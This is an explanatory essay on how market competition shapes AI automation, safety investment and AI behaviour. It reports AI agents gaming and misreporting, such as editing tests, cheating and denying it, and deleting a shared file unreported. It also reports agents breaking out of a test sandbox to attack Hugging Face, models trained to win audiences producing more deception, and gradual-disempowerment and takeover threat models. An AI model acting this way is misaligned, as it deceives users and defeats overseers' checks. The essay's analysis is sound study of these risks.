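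If the central bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom. Investment rises first, and later workers consume more than before, because the growth in output outweighs their smaller share of it. But at first, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak consumption may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, lower than the central bank can set it. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts, which lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes.

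In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms always automate as much as the technology allows, so these policies prevent the slump without slowing automation. This seriously challenges the case for a tax, because it suggests that existing economic policy could largely handle the danger of lost demand, at least while interest rates have room to fall. Fornaro and Wolf do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

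The argument also assumes that laid-off workers are slow to find comparable work. Studies of earlier layoffs found large, lasting losses of earnings, which supports a value of η below 1. But firms may create new tasks that only people can do, as they did after earlier waves of automation, and building data centres already creates skilled jobs. If displaced workers earned more than before, η would be above 1, and each firm would automate too little because its rivals would receive most of the extra spending. The right policy would then be a subsidy for automation.

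Economists disagree about which case is more likely. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth. Those who expected losses included Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose earlier work on automation supplied the framework for *The AI Layoff Trap*. A forecast of no net change does not determine η, because people's new jobs can pay less than their old ones.

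There is little sign of the trap in the data so far. The clearest sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, because cheaper technology would normally raise profits, at least for a while. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs are not yet large enough for this pattern to be visible, and they describe their result as a vulnerability.

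### Companies that run themselves

In the model, once AI is cheap enough, automating every task maximises the firms' combined profit. Firms would then make the same choice separately as they would together, so there is no excess automation for the tax to correct. Workers still lose their wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose replacing those wages with a basic income funded by a tax on profits, which assumes people can still tell the companies what to do.

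In 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch told a story in which companies adopt software that assists their managers, then let it take over more of the management. The companies closest to full automation negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they win business and trade more and more with each other. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities join with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, forming what Critch called a production web, which can operate without anything from companies outside it.

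Board members gradually lose track of whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, nobody can shut the companies down, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without. Competitive pressure to produce leads to this outcome without any AI system in the story having to plan a takeover, and the pressure would push in the same direction if different people or machines filled each role.

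Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they work for want), doubted that the story was coherent. He asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI works for its shareholders. A company loyal to its shareholders could also automate fully, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as they do. Competition might force it to invest heavily, but that doesn't determine what the shareholders eventually do with the proceeds.

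Christiano also asked for an example of a single decision in which a loyal AI chief executive would let its owners run out of food. Such a system could warn the board of the danger, and would have every reason to secure drinking water for its owners if they were about to lose it. Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce a company's efficiency very little, even over very long periods. On this view, a catastrophe requires AI systems that do not do what their owners want, a war, or a scramble for property with no clear owner.

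Critch argued that boards would give up control themselves. An AI chief executive that stops to consult its board is slower than one that doesn't, so the board tells it to consult less often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board may tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one. The AI is loyal in the sense that it follows the board's instructions, which the board gives under competitive pressure.

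Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A system that gets 9,999 of every 10,000 decisions right will still make about a hundred mistakes in a million decisions. Whether those mistakes lead to a loss of control depends on whether anyone notices and corrects them, and the boards have cut back that kind of checking.

Another participant in the discussion questioned whether serving shareholders would be enough. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by destroying another company they own shares in. Christiano's argument works best if owners can instruct a company to serve their broader interests as people, not just the value of its shares.

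### What keeping people in charge would cost

Much of this disagreement depends on how much human oversight slows a company and for how long. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could give a company a decisive advantage during an early period of rapid change. Suppose, with invented figures, that two rival companies start at the same size and the one without human oversight grows by 20% a year. If oversight reduces the other's growth to 19%, the unsupervised company will be 9% larger after ten years, which its rival can survive. If oversight reduces it to 10%, the unsupervised company will be 2.4 times as large.

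How much a company loses by keeping people in control also depends on the kind of control they want. Owners who only decide each year how to spend the profits barely slow the company down, while owners who approve each contract slow it a great deal, and the delay hurts the company more as the machines get faster. Christiano's reply holds only if the first kind of control is enough. For that, AI systems must pursue their owners' interests between annual meetings and report honestly at them, and the law must still enforce the owners' claims.

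Boards, like the repair startup, may also have less reason to pay for close supervision as the systems improve. In a 2025 working paper cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Bastani and Cachon found that paying people enough to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. The remaining mistakes are rare, but they may include the ones a board would most want to catch.

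Critch's story depends on fully automated companies beating those that combine people and AI, which may not happen even when an AI system is better than most individual people. *Organizing Intelligence* gives an example in which coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while writers score the reverse. A firm's competence in this example depends heavily on its weaker skill, so a firm of coders has a competence of only 1.8, but one with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both skills would outperform any of these people working alone, but a firm of its copies would produce less per worker than the mixed team if both coordinated equally well.

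If AI agents coordinate so well that each one produces more as the firm grows, large AI firms can suddenly displace human ones. Human firms can't sustain such gains, because people lose information whenever they pass work on and have aims of their own. Replacing people within mixed firms, by contrast, tends to be gradual, which would at least give boards and governments time to see what they were giving up. *Organizing Intelligence* cites tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Those models are now old, but the paper also reports that OpenAI researchers running thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still found it hard to get them to divide up the work.

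### When nobody needs people's cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow change could be just as dangerous as a sudden AI takeover. It extends the reasoning about companies to governments and culture. All three have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. That need gives people leverage, since workers can strike and customers can stop buying. If AI takes over most of this work, people lose that leverage, even if they keep their formal rights and no AI system seizes power.

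The effects in one area can also weaken the remedies in another. Companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax. Critch's story left it unclear why nobody stepped in while the companies were drifting away from human interests, and these political effects offer a reason. They also raise a problem for Christiano's reply, because an owner's right to instruct a company depends on courts enforcing it.

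The argument is about tendencies, however, and does not establish how strong they are. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but still have considerable political influence, because they vote and the law protects their claims. Gradual disempowerment would become irreversible only if such protections failed across many countries before people used them to defend themselves. Affordable AI systems that reliably worked for ordinary citizens could help them notice what was happening and organise against it.

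The timing of the basic income also matters. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms would not share their profits voluntarily, so a government would have to make them. Voters would have more power to demand this while firms still needed employees and governments still relied on taxing wages. At that stage, though, most people would still have jobs, and fewer would see the need for a basic income.

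## What competition does to the quality and safety of automated systems

The repair startup's AI system got 5% of its cases wrong no matter how many rivals the startup had. A real firm can spend money to lower its error rate, and its rivals affect how much it spends. The rivals' effect depends mostly on who notices a failure and when.

Buyers notice some failures quickly. If a travel agency's chatbot quotes the wrong fare, customers complain and the agency hears about it the same day. Buyers discover other failures too late to avoid them. A bookkeeping system that misreads a tax rule looks as good as any other until the tax office writes to the buyer three years later. Some failures hurt people who have no part in the sale, such as cyclists in the path of an automated delivery van.

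How soon a buyer notices a fault can depend on their technical skill. A programmer may spot a bug in AI-written code within minutes, while a shop owner finds out only when the till stops working.

### Mistakes that customers notice

Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies deals with mistakes that cost the agencies money soon after they happen. One company, the provider, trains a language model, and several agencies use it to serve their customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally how much to sell. At every step, each company knows what has already happened and anticipates what the others will do.

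An agency's cost per booking is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*x*^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *x* is the number of useful safety examples in the training data. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents, which equals *b* when *x* is 1. Its form comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows. The exponent β sets how fast they fall. If *b* is $10 and β is 0.5, avoidable accidents cost $1 a booking after 100 examples and 10 cents after 10,000, so early examples are worth far more than later ones.

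An agency's own examples count in full. The provider's examples are less relevant to the agency's work, so *n* of them count only as *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider count as much as 100 of the agency's own.

Each agency adds training examples until the next one would cost more than it brings in, including revenue from bookings taken from rivals. Agencies deciding together would not count those bookings, so they would stop training sooner. The firms in the driving-software example also wanted each other's customers, but they won them by releasing early, so the same motive led them to cut testing.

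The table shows the results of Tsoy's formulas for two agencies and for five, assuming that β is 0.5 and that customers see the agencies as fairly similar but not interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). The training behind each chatbot is set at 100 in the two-agency case.

| Number of agencies | Training when they compete | Training that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 83 |
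| 5 | 78 | 44 |

In both rows, the competing agencies train their chatbots more than would maximize their joint profit. But each agency trains its chatbot less when there are five agencies than when there are two, because it has fewer bookings from which to recover the cost. Adding competitors can therefore make every chatbot less safe.

Joint profit is also a low standard because it leaves out the customers. Tsoy calculates a second benchmark that adds what customers gain from cheaper trips. By that standard, agencies as similar as those in the table train too little unless there are more than seven of them. If customers see the agencies as nearly interchangeable (0.9 on the scale), they train too much with as few as three.

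Even this second benchmark omits the harm that accidents do to customers. Counting that harm can raise or lower the ideal amount of training. More training prevents some accidents, but it also makes the chatbot cheaper to run. Agencies then sell more trips with it, which can lead to more accidents because training cannot prevent them all.

### Who trains the shared model

The provider in Tsoy's model pays nothing when a chatbot goes wrong. It gains from safety training only because agencies will pay more for a safer AI model. The provider bears the whole cost of this training, but if bargaining gives it half of what an agency gains, it receives only half the benefit. The agencies would be better off paying the provider for more safety training, but each one negotiates alone.

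With equal bargaining power, a flat subscription fee and ρ at 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise joint profit, as long as the agencies still do some training themselves. Customers are no less safe, because each agency makes up the difference with its own training. But this wastes money, because five agencies pay separately for work that the provider could have done once.

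If the provider trains so much that the agencies add nothing, its training alone determines how safe every chatbot is. With the values in the table and equal bargaining power, the provider trains less than would maximize joint profit when it serves two agencies. It trains slightly more than that when it serves five, because competition makes the agencies value safety more than they would as a group.

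In an appendix, Tsoy considers several competing providers and finds that only the fees change. An agency that can threaten to switch pays less, but everyone trains as much as before. That result seems fragile because, in the simplest version, chance decides which provider serves which agency, so no provider can win clients by offering a safer model.

Minimum standards work fairly well in this setting. A standard for the agencies' chatbots has no effect if they already meet it. A higher standard makes the agencies train their chatbots more, and the provider trains its model at least as much as before. A standard for the provider's model never reduces total training either, but a moderate one may not raise it, because the agencies cut their own training enough to offset the provider's improvement. If a standard is too strict, agencies may give up their chatbots or the provider may leave the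 market.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard can make a product less safe. Their model has one provider and one firm. Tsoy's result differs, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler cost formula and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Tsoy also assumes that inspectors enforce the standards perfectly, which matters a good deal when companies have a reason to evade a standard.

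Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks because the cost formula treats accidents as a running expense that shrinks smoothly as data accumulates. A travel agency can learn from last month's complaints how much its chatbot's mistakes cost, but a frontier AI company can't estimate the cost of a disaster that way. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether frontier companies will be careful enough.

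### Better predictions and fewer satisfied users

Better technology may not serve users better, even when they can easily tell whether a system works for them. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that offer competing prediction systems to the same users, who each pick a system that tends to be right for them. In many of the cases examined, giving every company better data made predictions less accurate for users overall.

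In an invented example, three companies each sell an app that tells farmers whether to plant early or late. The best guess from the available data is right for 60% of farmers, and the opposite advice is right for the other 40%. If two companies give the best guess and the third gives the opposite, every farmer can find an app that works. The third company gets 40% of the farmers, which is more than the roughly 33% it would get by copying the others.

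Now suppose better data makes the best guess right for 70% of farmers. A company that gives the opposite advice would get only 30% of the market, so it does better to copy its rivals. All three apps then give the same advice, which is wrong for 30% of farmers. Each company's best guess has improved, but the share of farmers with a working app has fallen from 100% to 70%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also found the effect in simulations with image-recognition systems. The effect depends on each company offering the same system to everyone. A company that asked farmers about their soil could give some of them different advice, and many AI products do adjust to the user. The effect is likely to be strongest for groups that are too small for any company to cater to and whose needs a general-purpose system can't detect.

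### Faults that come to light too late

People disagree about how often buyers can judge work that they could not do themselves. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) describes an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to write an app for tracking customers. He could tell that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell in advance which programmers were competent. Jonathan Paulson replied that people buy expert work all the time because checking it is often easier than doing it, and that anyone can see whether an iPhone makes calls even though no single person could design one.

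Both are right about some products. A buyer can check an AI translation of a restaurant menu by watching what tourists order. But a mistranslated clause in a contract may do no harm until there is a dispute, and by then the buyer may have signed hundreds of contracts.

George Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how hidden faults can drive good products off the market. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad, and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

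The same can happen to firms that choose how good their product is. Suppose an AI system translates contracts at a cost of $6 a page, and a human translator's check costs another $4. An unchecked page is worth $7 to the buyer and a checked one $14. The check adds more value than it costs, but the buyer can't tell whether anyone did it. If buyers think half the firms check, they will pay up to $10.50 a page. At that price, a firm that checks earns 50 cents a page, and one that only claims to check earns $4.50. Some firms therefore stop checking. Once fewer than three firms in seven still check, buyers will pay less than $10, and the firms that check can no longer cover their costs.

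Buyers do learn eventually, and the fear of losing them can keep a firm honest. This works only if the customers are worth keeping, so an honest firm has to charge more than its costs (Klein and Leffler, 1981, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*; Shapiro, 1983, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*).

The size of that margin follows from comparing what a cheating firm gains with what it later loses. Say an honest firm earns a margin *m* on each page, and a firm that skips the check saves *s* more. After *T* years, the customers find out and all leave for good. The yearly interest rate is *r*, so a dollar next year is worth *d* = 1/(1 + *r*) today. If the firm would sell the same number of pages each year, cheating gains it *s* a page in each of the first *T* years, worth

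*s*(1 − *d*^*T*)/(1 − *d*) today.

It then loses the margin *m* in every later year, worth

*m* *d*^*T*/(1 − *d*) today.

Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives

*m* ≥ ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)*s*.

With an interest rate of 10% and a saving of $4 a page, the required margin rises quickly with the delay.

| Years before customers find out | Margin needed per page | Lowest price that keeps the firm honest |
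|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $10.40 |
| 5 | $2.44 | $12.44 |
| 10 | $6.37 | $16.37 |

A checked page is worth $14 to the buyer. In this example, reputation can keep the firm honest only if cheating is discovered within seven years. If cheating stays hidden for ten years, the firm would need a price above $14 to stay honest, and the buyer wouldn't pay that much.

Price competition tends to reduce this margin. Suppose customers would discover cheating after a year, and a rival offers checked pages for $10.20. The rival would earn 20 cents a page if it did the check and $4.20 if it didn't. It would need a margin of 40 cents for honesty to be worthwhile, so it has good reason to cheat. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know this and treat a suspiciously low price as a warning. Firms then compete by spending on things like advertising, which would be wasted if the firm lost its good name. In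 Shapiro's version, a new firm sells good work at a loss until buyers trust it, then recovers the loss through its later margin.

Buyers who compare only prices and promises will choose the rival at $10.20. Honest firms then have to either lose their customers or match its price, which leaves them too little margin to stay honest. Few buyers of AI services know how much a check costs or how long a firm could skip it without being caught, so price competition probably weakens the reward for honesty in many of these markets.

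Fast technical change makes this worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that customers will leave anyway because a competitor has released a better system. Future sales are then worth less to the firm, and the required margin rises from $0.40 to $1.50 if customers discover cheating after a year, and from $2.44 to $15.66 if they take five years. A large company that sells many products may be more careful, since a scandal over one of them can hurt the rest.

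### Newcomers with less to lose

A company with little reputation has less to lose by damaging it. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Safety versus Performance*, modelled an established AI company and a newcomer. The public punishes the established company if its model isn't safe enough, but pays less attention to the newcomer. Both train on data that reflects two partly conflicting aims, performance and safety, so the established company has to give up some performance to meet the stricter safety demand.

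The newcomer can therefore match the established company's performance with much less data. This makes it easier to enter a market that a few large companies might otherwise dominate, which is usually good for buyers. But the newcomer can compete partly because its model is less safe. As Tsoy points out, the paper is about barriers to entry, not how much established companies invest in safety, so it doesn't show whether they would lower their standards in response.

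Small newcomers also tend to have fewer users at first, so their failures may do less harm. Weaker demands on them become a bigger problem if they catch up in capability before anyone holds them to the same standards as established companies.

### Publishing how often AI agents cheat

AI systems that carry out long tasks sometimes make a task look finished without doing it properly, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The fault fits this theory closely. A user who sees that all the tests have passed may not realise that the system edited them.

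In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Users therefore can't rely on asking a system whether it cheated.

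User complaints reveal only some of the faults in AI systems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 17% describe destructive actions, such as deleting files, and 6% describe reward hacking. An AI system sorted the reports, and nobody verified the incidents. The percentages do not show how common each fault is, because users notice deleted files much sooner than successful reward hacking.

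Independent testing could help buyers find out about problems sooner. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The section on cheating reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

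OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and four models with freely downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so a company's reputation is a poor guide for buyers when its own models differ this much.

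Small differences in the ranking mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the test can distinguish it from a model that cheats half the time, but not reliably from models a few places above it.

A good score on cheating also doesn't imply a good score on other tests. The tracker includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Google models did best on that test. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company choosing an agent to read its incoming email would probably care more about this test than about the cheating scores.

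Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. In the reputation formula, a test that exposes a fault within weeks of a model's release reduces *T* to a small fraction of a year, so even a very small extra margin would give the developer a reason to fix the fault. This works only if buyers act on the scores, and the tracker is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

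Developers may also learn to do well on the tests without improving elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, which protects against memorised answers. But a developer could still concentrate on the kinds of scenario the tracker covers and neglect others.

Most public data on model safety still comes from developers, as iAfrica notes. Developers know their models best but would rather not publish embarrassing results. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

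Rivals can also test each other's systems. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. A competitor has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them. But it might exaggerate them, and two companies that expect to be tested again might agree, even tacitly, to test each other leniently.

### Faults that suit the buyer

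Cheating can also hurt people who never bought the system. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop this once it knew, because it was embarrassing and spoiled the test. Outsiders are in a weaker position when a system harms them in ways its buyer likes.

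In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues (2013) studied New York's mandatory vehicle emissions tests, which private garages carried out. Drivers want their cars to pass, but everyone who breathes the air nearby is better off if dirty cars fail. The researchers examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

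A nearby competitor can make it profitable for a garage to pass a dirty car illegally. To use invented numbers, suppose doing so risks penalties worth $20 on average. If the nearest rival is far away, failing the car costs the garage only $5 in lost future business, because most drivers will come back, so the garage does better by obeying the law. If there is a rival next door, failing the car costs $30, so the garage does better by breaking the law.

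The finding is a correlation, and it might arise because cars are cleaner in places with many garages, but that would not explain why garages with more competitors lost more of the drivers whose cars they failed. Bennett and colleagues also found signs that new garages used leniency to attract their first customers. Regulated test prices probably made this worse, because garages that couldn't compete on price had more reason to compete on leniency. So capping or fixing prices would not be a general remedy for the pressure that price competition puts on the translation firms.

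Buyers may want AI systems that favour them at other people's expense, like the landlord who wanted every heating complaint marked as non-urgent. A shop might prefer a sales chatbot that pressures customers into buying, and if one AI company refuses to supply it, the shop can go to another. More competition gives the shop more suppliers to choose from. Better information doesn't protect the people at risk in these cases, because the buyer already knows about the fault and chose the product partly for that reason.

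A related problem is that an ordinary business gains almost nothing from a model that is better protected against misuse for chemical or biological weapons. A chemical company may even find the protection a nuisance if the model also refuses legitimate questions. Gray Swan also measures how often people can trick a model into helping with these weapons. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second.

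Some buyers, such as governments, care about misuse, and a company whose model helped with an attack would face public anger. But people who want to misuse AI can pick the least protected model that is capable enough. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced a public ranking of safeguards by a nonprofit that researches AI security, and its headline puts the gap between frontier models at a hundredfold. With a gap that wide, a company that improves an already strong safeguard may annoy some customers and still prevent little harm, unless the companies with the weakest safeguards improve theirs.

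## Setting AI systems to compete with each other

In most of the cases so far, competition influenced choices made by people, such as how much to test or whether to pay for a check. AI systems now write adverts, answer customers and run small shops. If a company adjusts such a system according to which of its answers win business, competition changes how the system itself behaves.

### How winning customers trains a model

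A language model produces its answers partly at random, so it describes the same product differently each time. A company can therefore generate two sales pitches with the model, show both to customers and record which one they prefer. It then keeps only the preferred pitch and trains the model on it, which makes similar pitches more likely.

This can produce false claims even if nobody asks for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the model's pitches contain a false claim, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If a share *p* of all pitches is false, the share among the winners is

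*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches are false, and the second covers pairs in which only one is. With *p* at 2%, about 2.4% of the winners are false. If the retrained model reproduces that share and the company repeats the process, about 11% of pitches will be false after ten rounds.

Checking the winners before training on them could stop this growth. In the example, discarding one in six of the false winners would keep the share at about 2%. But the remaining false claims are the ones the check missed, so over time training favours claims that are hard to check.

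### How this differs from rewarding employees

Similarly, a sales commission rewards a sale regardless of how the salesperson made it, so salespeople who exaggerate may earn more than those who don't.

But an employee wants the money and decides what to do for it, so someone on commission can refuse to lie and accept lower pay. A model receives no wage, and training directly changes what it tends to write. If a firm moves its sales staff to a fixed salary, they immediately lose their reason to exaggerate. But a model that has learned to exaggerate will keep doing so until somebody retrains it or gives it instructions that override the habit.

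A salesperson who is tempted to lie may also worry about being fired, losing a licence or getting a bad reference. A model has no career to protect, so any restraint has to come from its training or from the company that runs it, which customers can sue.

A firm's 200 salespeople have different scruples. If the firm uses 200 copies of one model instead, a bad habit from training can appear in all of them at once, as the repair startup's errors did. But the firm also gains some control, because it can try a new version on thousands of test customers and go back to the old one if the results are bad.

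A company can also tell a model to make as much money as possible, without retraining it. This is closer to giving an employee a sales target, because the model still acts on the tendencies it learned in earlier training. Most tests in which models run competing businesses work this way.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They used two small models with freely downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience by taking on 20 personalities. Each simulated buyer, voter or reader saw two messages, wrote thoughts about them and picked one.

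El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns from whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, and from the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback adds training to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages, which gives the model information about why a message won.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original material and flagged harmful ones. The table gives the results for text feedback.

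| Setting and model | Contests won against untrained version | Type of harm | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
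| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Some of the false claims were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave the death toll as at least 78. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

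The best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. "Sales" here means contests won, and the increase is 6.3 percentage points above the 50% that two equally good models would each win. The 14.0% rise is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

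The headline election figures come from two different models. Llama gained 4.9 points of vote share, while Qwen produced 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The social media figures all come from one training run, in which Qwen gained 7.5 points, spread 188.6% more disinformation and encouraged harmful behaviour 16.3% more often.

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often and became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches also fit the idea of a bargain poorly, because misrepresentation rose by about 40% while the model won hardly any more contests. The increases are measured against untrained models, so part of them may come from retraining a model on its own writing, regardless of which pitches the audience chose.

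Simulated audiences can judge thousands of messages at low cost, and they can show the direction in which a training signal changes a model's behavior. They may also share some of people's preferences. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the sales gain, but it doesn't show that people preferred those pitches because of their false claims.

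The simulated buyers never received a product, so they couldn't return a case that turned out to be plastic, warn other buyers or remember the seller next time. The experiment shows what happens when the audience judges only the message, so it can't show how much deception would persist in a market where buyers later discover it.

### When opposite biases cancel out

Competition between biased AI systems can also produce honest advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved this for a user who consults several AI providers, none of which fully shares the user's interests. For example, the user could be a doctor choosing a treatment, and each provider could want the doctor to choose a particular company's drug.

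The main condition is that the user's interests lie within the mix of the providers' interests. Let *u* be the value of an outcome to the user and *U*ᵢ its value to provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*

differs from *u* by at most a small error ε for every possible outcome. Each provider may be strongly biased, as long as the biases roughly cancel out in some weighted average.

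In an invented example, drug A suits 60% of patients and drug B suits the other 40%. The providers know which drug suits each patient, but the doctor doesn't. The doctor gets 10 points for prescribing the right drug and none for the wrong one. Provider A gets the same points as the doctor, and also gets a bonus of 12 whenever the doctor prescribes drug A. Provider B gets the same bonus for drug B. The doctor always prescribes one of the two, so the average of the providers' points is the doctor's points plus 6, which meets the condition exactly.

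| Average points per patient | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither provider gives useful advice | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Only B advises, and recommends its own drug to 80% of patients | 6 | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| At least one provider tells the whole truth | 10 | 17.2 | 14.8 |

Without advice, the doctor prescribes A to everyone. This benefits provider A, so it would give no advice if it had no rival. But provider B then earns only 6 points, and it can raise that to 14.8 by telling the truth.

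B can do better by sometimes misleading the doctor. It recommends drug B to every patient who needs it and to enough of the others that the recommendation is right only half the time. The doctor then does no worse by following the advice, and B earns 15.6 points. However, this leaves A with 8.4 points, and A can get 17.2 by telling the doctor the truth. The only stable outcomes are those in which the doctor learns which drug is right.

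The general proof follows the same reasoning. In any equilibrium, a provider could switch to the advice a perfectly aligned system would give. The user would then learn the best action, and the result would be the same whichever provider switched. No provider gains by switching from an equilibrium, so each values the equilibrium outcome at least as highly as the outcome with perfect advice. The same is therefore true of the weighted average of the providers' values, which is within ε of the user's value for each outcome. The user's expected result is then at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider.

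The result fails if the providers share a bias. If both earned the bonus from drug A, each would get 18 points by saying nothing and 17.2 by telling the truth, and the doctor would learn nothing from either. Adding more providers with the same bias wouldn't help. Each drug company wants doctors to prescribe its own drug, but all of them may prefer that doctors prescribe something rather than advise rest. AI companies might all gain when customers use their products more, whether or not the customers benefit.

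The model also assumes that the user, here the doctor, knows how each provider's advice depends on the facts and draws the right conclusions from it. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn this from a product's past answers. They also prove versions of the guarantee with weaker requirements. In one, the user tries all the providers and then signs up with the one that gives the best results on average. This version holds even if no provider could tell the user everything, but the providers' interests must still cover the user's.

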